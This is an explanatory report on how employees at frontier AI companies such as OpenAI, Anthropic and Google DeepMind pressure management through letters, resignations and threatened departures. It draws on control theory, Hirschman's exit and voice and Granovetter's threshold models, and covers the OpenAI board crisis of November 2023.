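# How employees influence the decisions of frontier AI companies

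## What does it mean for employees to control an AI company?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their staff have no legal say, as employees, in what the company builds or when it releases a model. They can still sometimes put pressure on the people who make these decisions by signing letters, threatening to leave, resigning, arguing with their managers, and telling outsiders what they know.

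Employees of an AI company have almost no control in the sense used in company law, which is the right to make decisions. They sometimes have a fair amount in the looser sense used by engineers, which covers anything that keeps a system's behaviour within limits.

### Who is formally in charge

Formal control is decision-making authority granted by law, contract or a company's charter. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff. Investors' say depends on their voting rights, and regulators can forbid some conduct or attach conditions to it. The balance of power varies a good deal between frontier developers. At Meta, the founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds shares that carry most of the votes, so in practice the board cannot remove him against his will.

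OpenAI has a more unusual arrangement. It was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls that business, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may pursue other goals alongside profit. Anthropic is one too, and the form sets no limit on what investors can earn, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out. The Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's own board consists of seven independent directors and the chief executive, Sam Altman.

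State governments also helped decide who controls OpenAI, which negotiated its new structure for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists several commitments that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained. On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company may not consider stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee that stays with the nonprofit can order the company to halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Jennings also announced that the nonprofit alone would appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has scrutinised the restructuring, confirms the power to halt a release in its *November update* but describes the right to fire directors as non-exclusive. If so, someone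 else could remove a director whom the nonprofit wanted to keep.

The powers described so far exist on paper. Transformer also observed that the two boards were virtually identical at the time and that their members largely deferred to Altman, whom they are supposed to oversee. The one well-known attempt to use the strongest formal power ended badly for those who tried it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The staff had no vote in the matter, but they exercised informal control, meaning they influenced a decision they had no formal authority to make.

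### Control as engineers understand it

A thermostat is a simple example of control in the engineering sense, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) use it in their handbook for safety engineers. Suppose the thermostat is set to keep a living room between 19 and 21 degrees. It is the *controller*, and the air in the room is the process it controls. A sensor measures the air temperature, and this reading is the *feedback*. The thermostat uses the feedback to update its *process model*, which represents the current state of the room and, in a more elaborate device, might also include the temperature outside. When the process model shows 18 degrees, the thermostat turns on the heating, which is the *control action*. The air warms up, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop begins again.

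The loop can fail even when every part works. If somebody mounts the sensor right above a radiator, it will read 21 degrees while the far side of the room is at 15, and the heating will stay off because the process model no longer matches the room.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a general account of accidents on this idea, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods of safety analysis are designed to find the component that broke. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that something should have kept the system out of a dangerous state and did not, whether or not any component failed. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Engineers knew that unfolding the landing legs would produce false signals in the leg sensors, but nobody had written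 this into the software requirements. When the legs unfolded, the software registered a landing, and it cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

When the controller is a person, the process model is that person's beliefs about the situation. A chief executive deciding whether to release a model can approve the release, delay it or order more tests (control actions). The executive learns how the model behaves from test results and staff reports (feedback). This is the usual control loop inside a company, with management above employees.

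Employee influence reverses the control loop. The staff are the controllers, management's conduct is the process they control, and a letter or a resignation is a control action. This control depends on what the staff know, because they cannot push back against a plan they have not heard of. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticised Anthropic over a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for government to halt dangerous AI training. Part of his complaint was that Anthropic had promoted the draft privately, which made it difficult for both insiders and outsiders to object. Wiblin writes as an advocate and hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI.

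Counting staff pressure as control probably doesn't stretch the theory much. Leveson and Thomas include regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and even individual self-interest among the means of controlling safety. They also warn against confusing control with obedience. In their diagrams, an arrow from one box to another means that an order can be sent, not that it will be followed. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the authority to do so, but their decision was reversed. The standard diagram has no obvious place for upward pressure from people who have no right to command, so representing it takes some care.

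### Exit, voice and loyalty

Engineering gives a vocabulary for control but explains little about why people without authority would ever get their way. The standard starting point for that question is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman, which is about what happens when a firm, an association or a state gets worse in the eyes of its customers, members or citizens. They can leave, which Hirschman called *exit*, or try to change the organisation by objecting, which he called *voice*. Parents who dislike the local school, for example, can move their child to another or complain at school meetings. *Loyalty* is the attachment that leads some people to stay and complain when they could have left.

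Hirschman made two claims about how exit and voice interact. Easy exit can weaken voice. The parents who care most about teaching are often the first to move their children to another school, so the old school loses its most persistent critics, and its officials may even be glad to hear fewer complaints. But a credible threat of exit can strengthen voice, because a complaint is easier to ignore when the person making it has nowhere to go. The claims are compatible because critics' objections carry more weight when they could leave, but the school stops hearing those objections once they do.

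Political scientists have since argued about which effect dominates. In 2017, William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published a formal model in which voice has power only when backed by the threat of exit. Applied to a company, the model implies that management gives way if both it would lose more from the employee's departure than from conceding the point, and the employee would rather leave than give up the point. In that case the employee need not even complain, since management can foresee the departure and avoid provoking it. If that is right, some of the influence of AI company staff will leave no trace. For example, an executive might drop a plan because the research team would quit over it, without anyone having resigned or signed a letter.

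The objection to such models is that they assume people have already organised. Organising is the difficult part, and people who have no way out have the strongest reason to attempt it. When the price of water rises fivefold, no household can escape the increase by itself, so crowds gather to protest. Many AI researchers can easily leave their employer, since they could find work at a rival within weeks. But a researcher who fears that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe does not escape it by resigning. In that respect, such researchers are more like the households facing higher water bills, and they have reason to keep objecting after they leave.

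Hirschman's scheme needs a slight adjustment to account for employees who use both exit and voice. The political theorist Brian Barry argued in 1974 that these are two separate decisions, so a person can leave silently, leave loudly, stay and object, or stay and keep quiet. Several of the best-known departures from AI companies have been loud.

### Five means of influence

*Collective letters* put many names to one demand, which makes it harder to single out any signatory. How they influence a company depends on whom they address. The letter of November 2023 put direct pressure on OpenAI because it went to the company's board. In July 2026, employees addressed the US government instead. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported a thousand signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. They urged the government to slow the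 pace of AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A letter like that affects management only indirectly, if officials act on it or press coverage embarrasses the employer.

*Threatened departure* puts pressure on management directly, even in a private conversation. It also works through investors, whose stake may lose much of its value if the people who build the models leave. Wiblin thinks fear of departures also explains much of what outside critics achieve, because companies worry that their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and that hiring and keeping talent will become harder. This is his judgement about companies' motives, and he does not try to measure the effect.

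*Resignation* ends an employee's ability to threaten to leave. The company loses a skilled person, but losing one researcher among thousands usually does it little direct harm, so most of the effect has to come through the press. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left in September 2026 and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI within about a month of Coxon's departure, saying that the company did too little to assess and manage the risks of its models. Newsbeast's *«Καμπανάκι» από πρώην ερευνητές της OpenAI*, a Greek news report, covers both cases, which suggests that a resignation can get attention abroad when the person leaving gives reasons.

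*Internal dissent* covers objections that employees make inside the company, to a manager, an executive or a board member. It acts on management directly, but outsiders rarely see it, so nobody knows how often it succeeds. For example, Wiblin called on Anthropic's staff to speak up against the company's draft bill, and Anthropic has said that it will rewrite part of the text. But the draft had already met fierce criticism online, so outsiders can't tell how much the staff contributed.

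*Whistleblowing* is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Disclosure outside the company works through government or the press, for example by leading a regulator to investigate, a legislator to ask questions or a newspaper to publish. People can disagree about whether a disclosure is whistleblowing or ordinary work. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for allegedly sharing sensitive information with an external safety organisation. The researchers maintain that OpenAI had encouraged staff to consult such organisations and that board members and senior executives knew of their contacts (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

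### Whose influence, and towards what?

"Employees" includes research scientists, engineers, sales staff and lawyers. In the usual sense it also includes executives, some of whom hold formal control themselves. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) noted that vice presidents at Meta and Google supported the July 2026 letter, so the letter was not simply subordinates pressuring their superiors. Many founders also work full-time at the company while owning a large part of it. These groups want different things. A safety researcher may want a launch delayed for more testing, while a colleague expects the launch to raise the value of their shares. A founder may care most about keeping control of the company.

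How reliably employees influence a company is a separate question from which direction they push it. Employees respond to a bad decision only if they learn of it, agree that it is bad, and are willing to accept the consequences of opposing it. Even then, management may refuse to change it. Nobody sets the direction of their influence, which depends on who has joined the company, who has left, and what those who remain stand to gain or lose. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overcame a board whose formal duty was to a charitable mission, and people still disagree about whether the outcome was better or worse for safety.

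## Where does employees' bargaining power come from?

A threat to resign works only if management believes it and, as in the formal model by Clark, Golder and Golder, would lose more from the departure than from giving way. Management is likely to believe the threat if the employees have somewhere else to go and would lose little by leaving. The loss is likely to be large enough if they are hard to replace and enough of them act together, since a company with thousands of employees can survive the loss of almost any one of them.

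AI researchers get much of their bargaining power from the job market, while other employees at the same companies get less from it. High pay doesn't solve the separate problem of getting employees to act together.

### Staff who are hard to replace

Relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Their work affects how fast a company's models improve and how easily it attracts other researchers. Nolan draws on an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that follows technical staff through public information. In August 2026, the firm was tracking 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. That count leaves out managers and may miss some people, but it probably still overstates how many could run the training of a frontier model.

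Pay is a better guide to scarcity. In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting from its rivals for a new "superintelligence" team. The Decoder (2025) reported pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and at least ten such offers to people at OpenAI. Bloomberg put the package for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models, at $200 million over several years. For comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

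Meta disputes the best-known figure from that summer, Sam Altman's claim that it had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the figure was total compensation and that only a small number of leadership roles were offered that much, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Ordinary research scientists at Meta earned between $305,000 and $581,000 a year, before stock and bonuses that can double or triple the total (Fortune, 2025). The largest offers show how much a few people are worth to a company, but they don't show that an average engineer could win concessions by threatening to leave.

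Some companies have paid to hire a group of colleagues without buying the firm they worked for. Google spent more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Shazeer co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meta put $14.3 billion into the data-labelling firm Scale AI when it hired the founder, Alexandr Wang, as Coinlive's *AI Talent Wars Heat Up as Meta Tries to Lure OpenAI Engineers* reported. That money also bought a stake in the business, so it can't be treated as a price per person hired. Such deals matter for bargaining power because colleagues can move together, without having to choose between a better offer and their team. The people hired can still leave, as Shazeer did when he moved from Google to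 OpenAI in June 2026.

### Somewhere to go

Most people who leave one frontier developer could work at another. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, by Zeki's count. Others have raised money to start their own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, started one that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Moves can be very quick. Lilian Weng announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded. Reports that she would lead OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself appeared two days later, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

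Two firms have tried to measure how well each company keeps its staff. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm with a database of professionals' careers, checked how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results for four companies. Zeki instead divided the number of people each company hired by the number who left.

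| Company | Still there after two years (TechRepublic) | Hires per leaver (Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

A fast-growing company can have many hires per departure even if many people quit, so the ratio alone doesn't show how often people leave. Suppose OpenAI starts a year with 100 researchers and grows by 97. At 5.7 hires per departure, it gains a net 4.7 people for each one who leaves, so about 21 must have left. The same calculation gives about seven for Anthropic. These are only approximations, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios cover only 2025. They do suggest that OpenAI loses researchers at about three times Anthropic's rate, a wider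 gap than SignalFire's older figures for all staff imply.

DeepMind's position has changed most. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left, and it now hires roughly two. SignalFire also found that DeepMind's engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that OpenAI's were eight times more likely. SignalFire cautioned that some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving team.

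Staff outside research and engineering have weaker job prospects. SignalFire (2026) found that a dozen large technology companies were hiring 25% fewer people than in 2019. Hiring had fallen by 48% for designers and 36% for marketing staff, but only 11% for engineers. A designer's threat to resign over an AI company's policies is therefore less believable than a researcher's.

### What leaving costs

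An employer can make it harder to leave by restricting where people may work next. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining or founding a competitor for a set period. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all headquartered in California, where Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions. Section 16600.5 extends this to contracts signed elsewhere. An employer that tries to enforce a void clause commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue.

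Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where departing employees have less protection than in California. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains that a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show it is reasonable, but a court considers this only if somebody brings a challenge. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have such a clause, typically lasting around six months. Many people may obey unenforceable clauses because they assume they are bound by them or fear a lawsuit, in which the loser generally pays both sides' costs. Fortune (2025) described AI companies trying to keep elite researchers with "strict noncompetes" as well as very high pay. Given California law, those clauses would have most force in places like London.

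If a DeepMind researcher in London has a six-month noncompete clause, their threat to join a rival is less believable than the same threat from a researcher in San Francisco. The rival would have to wait half a year for someone whose knowledge is going out of date, and the researcher would have to spend that time away from the field. California's Section 16600.5, as written, seems to protect a Londoner who takes a job in California, but an English court does not have to follow Californian law.

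British ministers are considering several reforms to non-compete clauses, including a complete ban. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, prefers a ban below a certain salary and a limit on the length of clauses above it. AI researchers would presumably earn more than that, so they would still face non-competes, but shorter ones. The government warns in its working paper that employers might respond to a ban by withdrawing deferred pay from people who leave for a competitor.

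Deferred pay can keep employees from leaving even where they are legally free to go. AI companies pay part of their staff's compensation in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) in instalments over several years. For example, a researcher might receive shares worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, in a company whose share price then rises fivefold. After two years, the researcher would own half the shares and would forfeit the other half, now worth $10 million, by resigning. The rise in share price alone would have made the job much more expensive to leave. Real valuations have also risen steeply. OpenAI's went from $500 billion to $852 billion between its last two staff share sales, though part of that rise was new money from investors.

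Employees of a private company can't easily sell even their vested shares, because the shares don't trade on a stock exchange. They depend largely on tender offers, which are sales at a time and price the company arranges. OpenAI ran one worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and another worth $6.6 billion in October 2025. It has since bought back about $7 billion of shares itself, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026.

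A tender offer can weaken an employee's bargaining power before it happens and strengthen it afterward. An employee who expects to sell shares in three months has a reason to stay and avoid trouble until then, especially if the company might exclude people who leave. After the sale, they may have enough savings to resign without another job. OpenAI's latest buyback included former employees, which gives employees less reason to wait.

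Share clawbacks are contract terms that let a company take back shares an employee already owns, for example if the person joins a competitor or breaks a promise not to criticise the company. They are harsher than ordinary vesting, under which employees who leave lose only the shares they have not yet earned. Clawbacks can also discourage criticism long after an employee has left.

A stock-market listing would make it easier for employees to sell their shares. Anthropic has considered letting existing shareholders sell some stock in its planned listing, followed by unusually long lock-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Lock-ups, during which existing shareholders may not sell, generally apply to former employees too, so they delay everyone's sales without penalising those who leave.

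California's Assembly Bill 692 also significantly limits employers' power to reclaim bonuses, training costs and relocation payments from people who leave, under contracts signed since 1 January 2026 (Proskauer, *New Restrictions on California's Stay-or-Pay Provisions*, 2026). Employers can still require leavers to repay retention bonuses within set limits (Fisher Phillips, *California Legislature Passes Law Banning Stay-or-Pay Provisions*).

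A rich enough rival can make up for most of what an employee loses by leaving. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Meta's offers in 2025 included compensation for shares that recruits forfeited by leaving. Some of the Meta stock in those offers also vested immediately. But a rival pays only for people it wants to hire, so a researcher who resigns to warn the public and joins no competitor bears the whole loss. Some losses are also hard to make up for with money. Several OpenAI employees wondered whether they would have as much influence at Meta, even with the enormous pay.

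### Enough people acting together

An employee who might gladly join 500 colleagues in signing a protest letter may not want to sign first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In Granovetter's example of a riot, "instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while respectable citizens with a lot to lose from arrest may wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd has joined.

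The same model can describe a letter in which staff threaten to resign. Suppose 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one name and signs, then the person with a threshold of 2 sees two names and signs, and so on until all 100 have signed.

If one researcher were slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the instigator would still sign, but nobody else would, because the list would have only one name on it and nobody would have a threshold of 1. The average threshold would rise from 49.5 to 49.51. An outsider comparing the two letters would probably conclude that one workforce was furious and the other content, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

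Real groups may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such small changes, and so more predictable. In the stalled example, if one person signs on impulse, the list has two names, which is enough for the two people with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow.

A job offer from another firm lowers an employee's threshold because it reduces what they would lose if dismissed. Suppose an employee values taking part in the protest at $1 million and would lose $2 million if dismissed for it. The chance of dismissal is 100% for someone who signs alone and falls by one percentage point for each colleague who has already signed. The employee will sign once 50 colleagues have, because the expected loss is then $1 million. If an outside offer cuts the loss from dismissal to $1.25 million, the threshold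 falls to 20. If it cuts the loss to $1 million or less, the threshold is zero and the employee becomes an instigator, willing to sign first. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would show the same pattern.

In the stalled letter, all 100 people sign if a single job offer lowers one of the two thresholds of 2 to 1. An offer open to everyone is more reliable because it lowers many thresholds at once, so the result does not depend on which person a recruiter calls. Microsoft made such an offer to OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

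An outside offer helps a protest while its holder stays and uses it as insurance, but it may ruin the protest if they leave early. In the original group, all 100 people would have signed. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 takes a job elsewhere before the letter circulates, the remaining 99 have thresholds of 0, 2, 3 and upwards, so only the instigator, whose threshold is 0, signs. This is Hirschman's worry about easy exit in its simplest form.

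People also tend to leave in groups. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed soon after. In August four well-known Google researchers, including the chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found the start-up Discovery Loop. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that research-minded people were founding companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". One departure may have made others more willing to leave, although colleagues with the same frustrations might also leave at the same time without influencing each other.

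### Pressure without protest

Employees can influence a company just by choosing where to work. A company that slows down to be careful may lose researchers who want to build the most capable models. One that looks reckless may have trouble keeping and recruiting people who care about safety. Executives who expect either problem have a reason to adjust their policy before anyone complains.

There is some evidence that researchers leave laboratories they think are falling behind. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left because of cash-heavy offers from rivals, valuable shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. They did not give safety as a reason.

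Another reason was that some people had joined DeepMind to do open-ended research and disliked being told to build products. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had also tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Hurd observed that DeepMind's hiring balance worsened over the same period. But Meta was also making its enormous offers in 2025, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much the publishing rules mattered.

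The evidence on safety is less direct. Engineers have moved towards Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful developer, and this fits Wiblin's view that a company's reputation affects whom it can hire and keep. Anthropic had the best retention of the four companies in the table even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's pay. People may have stayed because they believed in its mission, or just as easily because they expected their shares to rise. According to 新智元, Amodei has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money. If he is right, Anthropic's workforce would become less likely to leave over safety as it grows.

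SignalFire and Zeki count moves but don't record why people moved, so their data can't be used to measure the size of these two effects. A proper estimate would compare departures before and after a company slowed its work or loosened its safety rules, using a rival that had done neither as a control. It would also have to account for changes in pay and share prices, which have been so large that they could easily hide a moderate effect of either kind.

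Even if employees were as willing to leave over carelessness as over slowing down, a company that slowed down would probably lose people sooner. Researchers can see from public benchmarks when their company has fallen behind, and competitors' recruiters will point it out. Carelessness is harder to see from outside the company, and often from other teams within it, so a company may be careless for some time before the employees who would leave over it find out.

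## Why did almost all OpenAI staff threaten to leave in November 2023?

On 20 November 2023, 747 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees told the board that they might leave unless it resigned and brought back Sam Altman, whom it had dismissed three days earlier. By the end of the next day Altman was chief executive again.

The signatories had different reasons, and some signed even though they distrusted Altman. Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several of the main participants testified under oath, in depositions or at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. They were describing events from roughly two or more years earlier, and some had reputations or very large shareholdings to protect, so it helps to compare their accounts with what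 people said and did at the time.

### Five days

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, Brockman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer service Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made their job harder, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him, according to The Information.

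Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating to get their jobs back. Meanwhile, the remaining directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, as Sutskever confirmed at the trial (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). Sutskever, who disliked the idea, recalled in his October 2025 deposition that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly.

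On Sunday night the directors refused to reinstate Altman and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. It had also committed to hiring anyone else at OpenAI who wanted to join them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

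The staff letter appeared on Monday morning, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories wanted every current director to resign, the board to appoint two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman to return. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which did not commit them to leaving, but two sentences later they promised to take this step "imminently" if the board refused. The first public count was 505 signatures, rising to more than 700 by the afternoon and 747 by the end of the day. The signatories included Sutskever, who had posted that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

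The board gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board made up of Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo (Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). The signatories did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo, one of the directors they wanted removed, kept his seat, Hurd did not join, and neither Altman nor Brockman was on the new board.

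### Why the board lost

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and, in principle, good reason to do so if they no longer believed him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission (Piedmont Exedra). But a board that dismisses its chief executive still needs staff to run the company.

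The directors had many reasons for removing Altman but told staff very little about them. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year. At the outside directors' request, he had compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal and that the directors had seen a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them. A pattern of many small incidents is harder to convey than one scandal, and the directors didn't give staff the memo or a summary of it. In their letter, the employees complained that they had asked for specific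 facts many times and received no written evidence.

Some of the silence resulted from how the directors had prepared. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it by self-deleting email because he feared a leak. Secrecy may have been the only way to reach a vote, but it gave staff, and reportedly Microsoft, no warning of the decision. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the decision either way.

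Other people then gave staff their own explanations for Altman's firing. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote in a memo to staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Employees who might have supported the board on safety grounds now had a senior executive's word that safety was not the issue.

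In a meeting with the executives, Toner made the board's position harder to defend. By Sutskever's account, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. There is a serious argument for her answer, since the nonprofit's duty was to humanity and in principle it could be right to let the company fail. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in some extreme circumstances, but not in these. The employees cited Toner's remark in their letter as proof that the directors were unfit.

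The directors also had no leader whom the staff would accept. Murati, the caretaker chief executive, did not support Altman's dismissal, though she had seemed a natural choice because her complaints had helped to make the case against him. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". She testified that Altman had sown distrust among executives and had at times deceived her, but also that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She and Altman also exchanged messages while he was out of his job.

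The directors replaced Murati with Shear after two days, and the signatories added this to their grievances. Shear started with little support. He promised to investigate Altman's firing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), and assured people that he would not have taken the job without the board's backing for commercialising the models (The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*). By Monday afternoon Vinod Khosla, an early investor, had called on him to quit.

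Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go. Because it was open to everyone at once, it lowered the risk of signing for the whole workforce, in terms of Granovetter's threshold model. It also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Directors who believed that OpenAI's collapse might serve the public good would be hard to sway by threatening it, but if most of the researchers moved to Microsoft together, their work would continue at a company over which the nonprofit had no authority. The Guardian quoted a post on X in which a researcher named Noam wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" without Altman and Brockman.

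Microsoft had little reason to help the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked for Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know that Microsoft planned to hire the staff. That plan had made the employees' position much stronger.

The letter was one of several pressures on the board. OpenAI's venture investors were exploring legal action, and Thrive Capital, one of the largest, was trying to arrange Altman's return. Toner said a company lawyer had told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. On Monday night, when the letter had 747 signatures, the three remaining opponents of Altman's return had still not agreed to it. They agreed a day later, after more negotiation. We can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the investors.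 The two pressures were also linked, because the investors' money was at risk mainly if the staff left.

### Would they have gone to Microsoft?

Far fewer employees would probably have left than signed the letter. In December 2023 current and former employees told Business Insider that they did not much want to work for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic, and where they expected to lose money. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarised the report, in which a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Microsoft regarded mass hiring as a last resort, and some of its own employees resented the plan (Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*).

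The threat to leave OpenAI was more believable than the threat to join Microsoft. According to the same summary, insiders said that staff were ready to leave but planned to look for jobs at other AI start-ups. Other companies were trying to hire them. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Mustafa Suleyman invited people to join his start-up, Inflection, and an investor in OpenAI said that rivals were "crawling all over" its staff.

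The threat could also work even if some signatories didn't mean it. If one signatory in four had left, OpenAI would have lost about 187 people, nearly a quarter of the company. The people with the best offers would have been the most likely to leave and the hardest to replace.

Employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the outcome that a board worried about careful development had most reason to fear, though they were probably more likely to disperse across several firms. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown, observed at the time that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow the pace of innovation (Fortune). The directors might have tolerated that. Moving everyone to Microsoft would have kept the team together and removed the nonprofit's oversight.

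On Monday the directors were reportedly prepared to find out how many people would really quit. They never did, so nobody knows.

### Why people signed

The letter shows how many people were willing to sign the demand, but not how many did so because they admired Altman, wanted their money or feared for the company.

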